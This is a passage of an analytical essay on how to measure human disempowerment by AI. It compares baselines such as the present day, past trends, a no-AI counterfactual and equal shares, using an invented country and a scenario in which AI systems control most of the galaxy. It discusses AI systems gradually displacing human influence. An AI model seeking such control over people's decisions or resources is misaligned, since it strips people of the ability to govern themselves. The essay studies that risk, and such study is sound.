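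With equal shares, everyone else started 45 below their fair share and lost another 5, which leaves them 50 below it (−50 = −5 − 45). Skilled employees started 20 above their fair share and lost 20, so they end up at it (0 = −20 + 20). Combining the two equations splits everyone else's loss of 5 into a gain of 10 from AI and a loss of 15 that would have happened without it (−50 = +10 − 15 − 45). Nearly all of their shortfall therefore predates AI's effects, and AI made it smaller.

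A gap from the trend is the effect of AI plus the error in the trend line as a forecast of the world without AI. Skilled employees are 26 behind the 2006 trend because AI set them back 15 and the line overestimated their prospects by 11. For owners, the two parts are −10 and +10, so the gap is zero even though AI had an effect. A gap from the trend shows that something unexpected happened, but AI is only one possible reason.

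The baselines therefore measure different things. The present-day baseline measures change, the no-AI baseline measures what AI caused, the trend baseline measures how unexpected the change is, and the fair-share baseline measures injustice. A minimum level is a test of whether people have enough influence left.

### Early warning

A warning has to come while people can still act on it, so it can't wait for a good estimate of what the world would be like without AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices until people have given up their authority. It suggests that methods similar to time-series forecasting or longitudinal studies might reveal the loss before the worst effects. A longitudinal study measures the same subjects repeatedly, so it can use the present day as a fixed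 baseline. A time-series forecast extends past data, which gives a trend baseline.

These methods detect different losses. If the monitoring office uses 2026 as a fixed baseline, skilled employees trigger its alarm for a 6-point loss at the 2036 review. But their influence had been rising before 2026. The 2006 trend line puts them at 41.5 in 2031, when they actually settle 35. Measured against the trend, that 6.5-point gap would trigger the alarm five years earlier.

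Everyone else's influence falls more slowly than the trend line, so a comparison with the trend would never raise an alarm. If they keep losing 5 decisions every twenty years, the comparison with 2026 will raise an alarm in 2051. An office that wants early warning should make both comparisons and investigate whenever either raises an alarm. Some of those investigations will be unnecessary, but a loss that goes unnoticed may become impossible to reverse.

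The office also needs something to measure in the years between full reviews. *Gradual Disempowerment* recommends indicators of feedback between the economy, culture and the state, such as how far AI systems take part in lobbying and financial regulation. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, warns that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. For example, programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost nothing important. The post suggests adding evidence such as interviews with users, and checking whether people can still predict what a system will do.

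Suppose AI systems draft 90% of decisions in each of two tax offices. In one, officials can predict how the system will treat a new kind of claim and change its rules when they disagree. In the other, nobody knows how the system sorts claims. Counting AI-drafted decisions would give the same result for both offices, although the second has probably lost far more influence.

### Responsibility

To hold somebody responsible for a loss, we need to know what difference they made. The no-AI baseline measures that difference for AI as a whole, and by that measure AI is responsible for 15 of the 20 decisions that skilled employees lost.

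A government that let firms release the systems made a different choice, so it should be judged against the stricter rules it could have adopted. By that comparison it is responsible for everyone else's shortfall of 5, and ministers who reply by pointing to the benefits of AI do not address that shortfall.

For a single firm, the comparison must also account for rivals who would have done the same, as Alder and Birch showed. It should still be between what the firm did and what it could have done.

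### Compensation

Courts usually set compensation to put victims where they would have been without the wrong. Applied to influence, this rule has a strange result. Because of AI, skilled employees lost 15 decisions and owners lost 10, so the country would owe them 25 in total. AI systems settle only 15. The other 10 would have to come from everyone else, who make up three quarters of adults. Their influence would drop from 25 decisions to 15, partly to help a group that already has eight times its equal share.

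The no-AI baseline is therefore not enough to decide whether to compensate a group for a loss, because we also need to know whether the group had a right to what it lost. Judged by equal shares, skilled employees have no claim to more influence in 2046, since they settle exactly their share. They may still have a claim to money or retraining, because many of them planned careers around the influence they had in 2026.

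In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) defends the comparison with a person's earlier state, which most philosophers reject in favour of the counterfactual one. Her account combines comparison with the idea that being badly off is itself a harm. If a fall from an earlier level can be a harm, skilled employees can complain about all 20 decisions, including the 5 they would have lost without AI. But an AI firm asked to pay for those 5 could fairly reply that it didn't cause their loss. Deciding whether someone has been harmed can therefore require a different baseline from deciding who should pay.

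Everyone else has a claim that doesn't depend on a loss. *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, by Tahzib, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that one can harm a person "by denying him what is due to him" and calls it a common misconception that harm always leaves someone worse off than before. On his view, everyone else may have suffered harm in 2026, when they were 45 decisions short of an equal share. Compensation from AI firms couldn't put that right. If the country took all 15 decisions back from AI systems and gave them to everyone else, they would settle 40 and still be 35 short, and owners hold those 35.

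### Catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* counts disempowerment as existential only if the loss of influence is both extensive and permanent. The death toll is a poor guide to this, because a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while the survivors of an enormous disaster might still be able to recover. A present-day baseline can show how extensive a loss is, but neither that baseline nor a fair-share one can show whether people could reverse the loss.

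The best standard here is therefore the minimum influence people need to regain influence. But a minimum for humanity as a whole doesn't account for how the remaining influence is divided among people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* acknowledges that its score for human agency doesn't settle this. If owners made all 85 of the decisions left to people in 2046 and could take back the other 15 at will, humanity could recover its influence, but 95% of people could not recover theirs. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on what those people are entitled to.

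### Who gains from the choice

If each group could choose any baseline, owners would pick the no-AI baseline, which gives them 50 of the 100 decisions, skilled employees would pick the 2006 trend (46), and everyone else would pick equal shares (75). Their claims would add up to 171 decisions.

AI firms have no lost share to restore, but they want to protect their reputation. They could point out to everyone else that this group would have had 10 fewer decisions in a world without AI. That comparison wouldn't impress skilled employees, so the firms could instead tell them that people still settle far more than the minimum of 50 decisions.

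American lawyers have argued about a similar problem for decades. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that limited bakers' working hours. *Lochner's Legacy*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argues that the Court of that period treated the existing distribution of wealth as natural, so redistributing wealth looked like interference and doing nothing looked neutral. David Bernstein disputes this history in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*. In *Reply Lochnering* (2003), Sunstein concedes that his article was not legal history, but maintains that the Court used baselines from the common law, the rules judges had built up over time, to question laws such as minimum wages.

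A baseline can protect those who already have the most. Suppose that in 2046 parliament moves 10 decisions from owners to new citizens' assemblies, which leaves owners with 30. Owners then have a quarter less influence than the day before, but no less than in 2026, and still six times an equal share. If the constitution forbids parliament to disempower any group and courts compare each reform with the day before, this reform is illegal, as is almost any other that moves influence from one group to another.

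It would help to decide which baseline to use for each purpose before the figures exist. In 2026, owners don't know whether AI will reduce or increase their influence, so they have less reason to press for one baseline over another.

### Keeping Earth and losing the galaxy

The invented country has a fixed total of 100 decisions. The total grows in the case Bales describes, where people keep most of Earth's resources and AI systems control the rest of the Milky Way. Suppose people still settle 100 decisions about Earth, and AI systems settle 9,900 about the rest of the galaxy. People settle as many decisions as before, but their share has fallen from 100% to 1%.

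| Standard | Decisions people would settle | Gap in number | Gap in share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present day | 100 of 100 | 0 | −99 |
| Past trend | 100 of 100 | 0 | −99 |
| No AI, people stay on Earth | 100 of 100 | 0 | −99 |
| No AI, people settle the galaxy | 10,000 of 10,000 | −9,900 | −99 |
| Equal shares, AI systems have no interests | 10,000 of 10,000 | −9,900 | −99 |
| Equal shares, AI systems have interests and outnumber people 99 to 1 | 100 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
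| Minimum of half | 5,000 of 10,000 | −4,900 | −49 |
| Minimum of control over Earth | 100 of 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Bales calls humanity largely disenfranchised in this case because it has no say in the broadest sweep of civilisation, which implies that the share is what matters. Someone could reply that decisions about distant stars don't concern us. If the 9,900 decisions never affect Earth, the definition used for the invented country would exclude them, and people would still make 100% of the decisions that count. So we have to decide whose civilisation it is before we can apply any baseline.

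*Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) makes the strongest case that, judged against the present day, little has changed. It argues that the median person already has almost no influence over the economy, technology or the government, and so might not mind much if AI systems took over from the people who do. It accepts that the change would be very bad for humanity considered as a single agent. Tiny individual losses can add up to a large collective one. If everyone else in the invented country numbers 75 million, then out of every 100 decisions each of them settles 0.4 millionths of one in 2026 and 0.33 millionths in 2046. Nobody would notice the difference, but together they settle 5 fewer decisions in every 100.

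The past trend adds nothing in this case, since people have never settled a decision about another star system.

The verdict under the no-AI baseline depends on whether people would ever have left Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, whose title uses "baseline" to mean the default outcome, describes a future much like Bales's, in which people live well on a tiny part of the reachable universe. It compares this with a world where people wait, perhaps for 1,000 years, before creating AI systems that can outgrow them, and so could claim far more of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. By that comparison the loss is enormous. It would eventually affect how people live, because having fewer resources would limit how far their minds could grow and how long their civilisation could last.

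One objection to a 1,000-year pause is that people might destroy themselves while they wait. The post replies that nearly all the dangers of that period come from people, and that a society able to agree on such a pause could probably manage the other dangers too. That is plausible for the first few decades, but a ban would have to outlast every government that signed it, and no arms treaty has come close to lasting 1,000 years.

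The fair-share verdict depends on whether the AI systems have interests and on how many there are. People have plenty if the baseline is instead a minimum based on material needs. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* estimates that even a billionth of the stars would amount to hundreds of galaxies, enough for trillions of people to live in abundance.

A minimum based on being able to keep that influence is harder to meet, because it depends on why the AI systems leave Earth alone. Bales suggests that the systems might care a little about people, or that people might have weapons destructive enough to make an attack on Earth too risky. In either case people make every decision about Earth, but they might be unable to keep that control if the systems' goals changed or the systems found a defence against the weapons. People are safely above this minimum only if their control would survive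 such a change.

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes something very like Bales's outcome as a safeguard. Earth or the solar system would be reserved for people forever, so that they could think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their lives. A guaranteed Earth is an enormous gain compared with extinction, but small compared with a say over the whole galaxy.

### Naming a loss and judging it

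Bales thinks that the more undesirable the Milky Way outcome is, the more reasonable it is to describe it as disempowerment.

A reader commenting on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* complains that "disempowerment" covers both a world where people receive less than 1% of all income but live very well and one where AI systems keep people poor and oppressed. The commenter finds the first world acceptable and the second much worse. If the word covers both, calling people disempowered doesn't tell us whether to worry.

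A fair-share baseline might seem unavoidable. If an outcome has to be bad to count as disempowerment, we need a standard for what people ought to have, and a fair share is such a standard.

But a loss of influence can be bad without being unfair. Suppose an earthquake destroys a town's records and phone lines, and for a year nobody can change how its schools, roads or hospitals run. No one has taken the townspeople's influence or received more than their due, but it's still bad that the town can't govern itself. If AI systems filled the galaxy with something worthless, that would also be a terrible waste, even if no one had a right to the stars. When Bales asks whether the systems' civilisation would be morally desirable, he is asking about its value, not about how anyone should divide the galaxy. Calling an outcome disempowerment may therefore require a value judgement, but not necessarily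 one about fairness.

Someone who opposes an outcome can also describe it neutrally first and then argue that it is bad. "People's share fell by 99 percentage points" only describes the outcome, but "disempowerment" often describes and evaluates at once, as "cruel" does. Philosophers call such words "thick concepts". Bales treats "domination" as one and thinks that avoiding them altogether would be needlessly constraining. Starting with a neutral description also avoids the circularity problem in moral accounts of coercion.

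Fairness becomes unavoidable when people have competing claims to the same influence. We can describe humanity's loss of the galaxy without a theory of fair shares, but we need at least part of one to say which people should regain control over a decision.

### Reporting several baselines together

An honest account of everyone else's position in 2046 would compare it with several baselines. They settle 25 decisions, 5 fewer than in 2026, 10 more than they would without AI, 5 fewer than they would under stricter rules, and 50 fewer than an equal share. Oberman similarly splits his index of individual loss into parts, because the total alone hid what the driver had lost.

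The gaps are not equally reliable, so each needs a range. If the estimate of the world without AI could be as wrong as the trend line through past democracy scores, the effect of AI on everyone else could be anything from a gain of 25 to a loss of 12. The fall of 5 since 2026 doesn't depend on that estimate. The loss of 15 for people as a whole doesn't either, provided that people would have decided everything in a world without AI.

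Averaging the gaps would be a mistake. For everyone else, the gap is −5 against the present day, +11 against the 2006 trend, +10 against the no-AI baseline and −50 against equal shares, an average of −8.5. That average doesn't correspond to any question people have asked, and it would change if somebody added another theory of fairness to the list.

Most conflicts between baselines disappear once it is clear what the decision depends on. Suppose parliament considers banning AI because everyone else has lost 5 decisions since 2026. That loss is a reason to do something, but it doesn't show that a ban would help. If a ban led to something like the world without AI, everyone else would lose another 10 decisions. To choose the remedy, parliament should use the no-AI baseline or, better, the comparison with stricter rules.

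Some conflicts remain. Suppose parliament does adopt the stricter rules in 2046 and has to decide who gets the 15 decisions that AI systems now settle. If it divides them in proportion to each group's shortfall, the result depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Owners | Skilled employees | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present day (2026) | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Trend from 2006 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| No AI | 6 | 9 | 0 |
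| Equal shares | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The fair-share baseline seems the right one here, because parliament is deciding who ought to have influence, and the other gaps only explain how the groups came to have what they have. Skilled employees could object that losing something is worse than never having had it, and that they have lost the most. That is a good reason to help them adjust, such as by paying for retraining, but a weak reason to give skilled employees more than an equal share permanently, because those who start work later, such as an engineer starting in 2047, have lost nothing.

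People who reject equal shares will also reject this answer, so parliament may have to settle the matter by a vote. A minimum level of human influence then matters most, because it limits what any vote may give away. Parliament can later correct an unfair division of the 15 decisions, but only if people still have enough influence to reopen the question.
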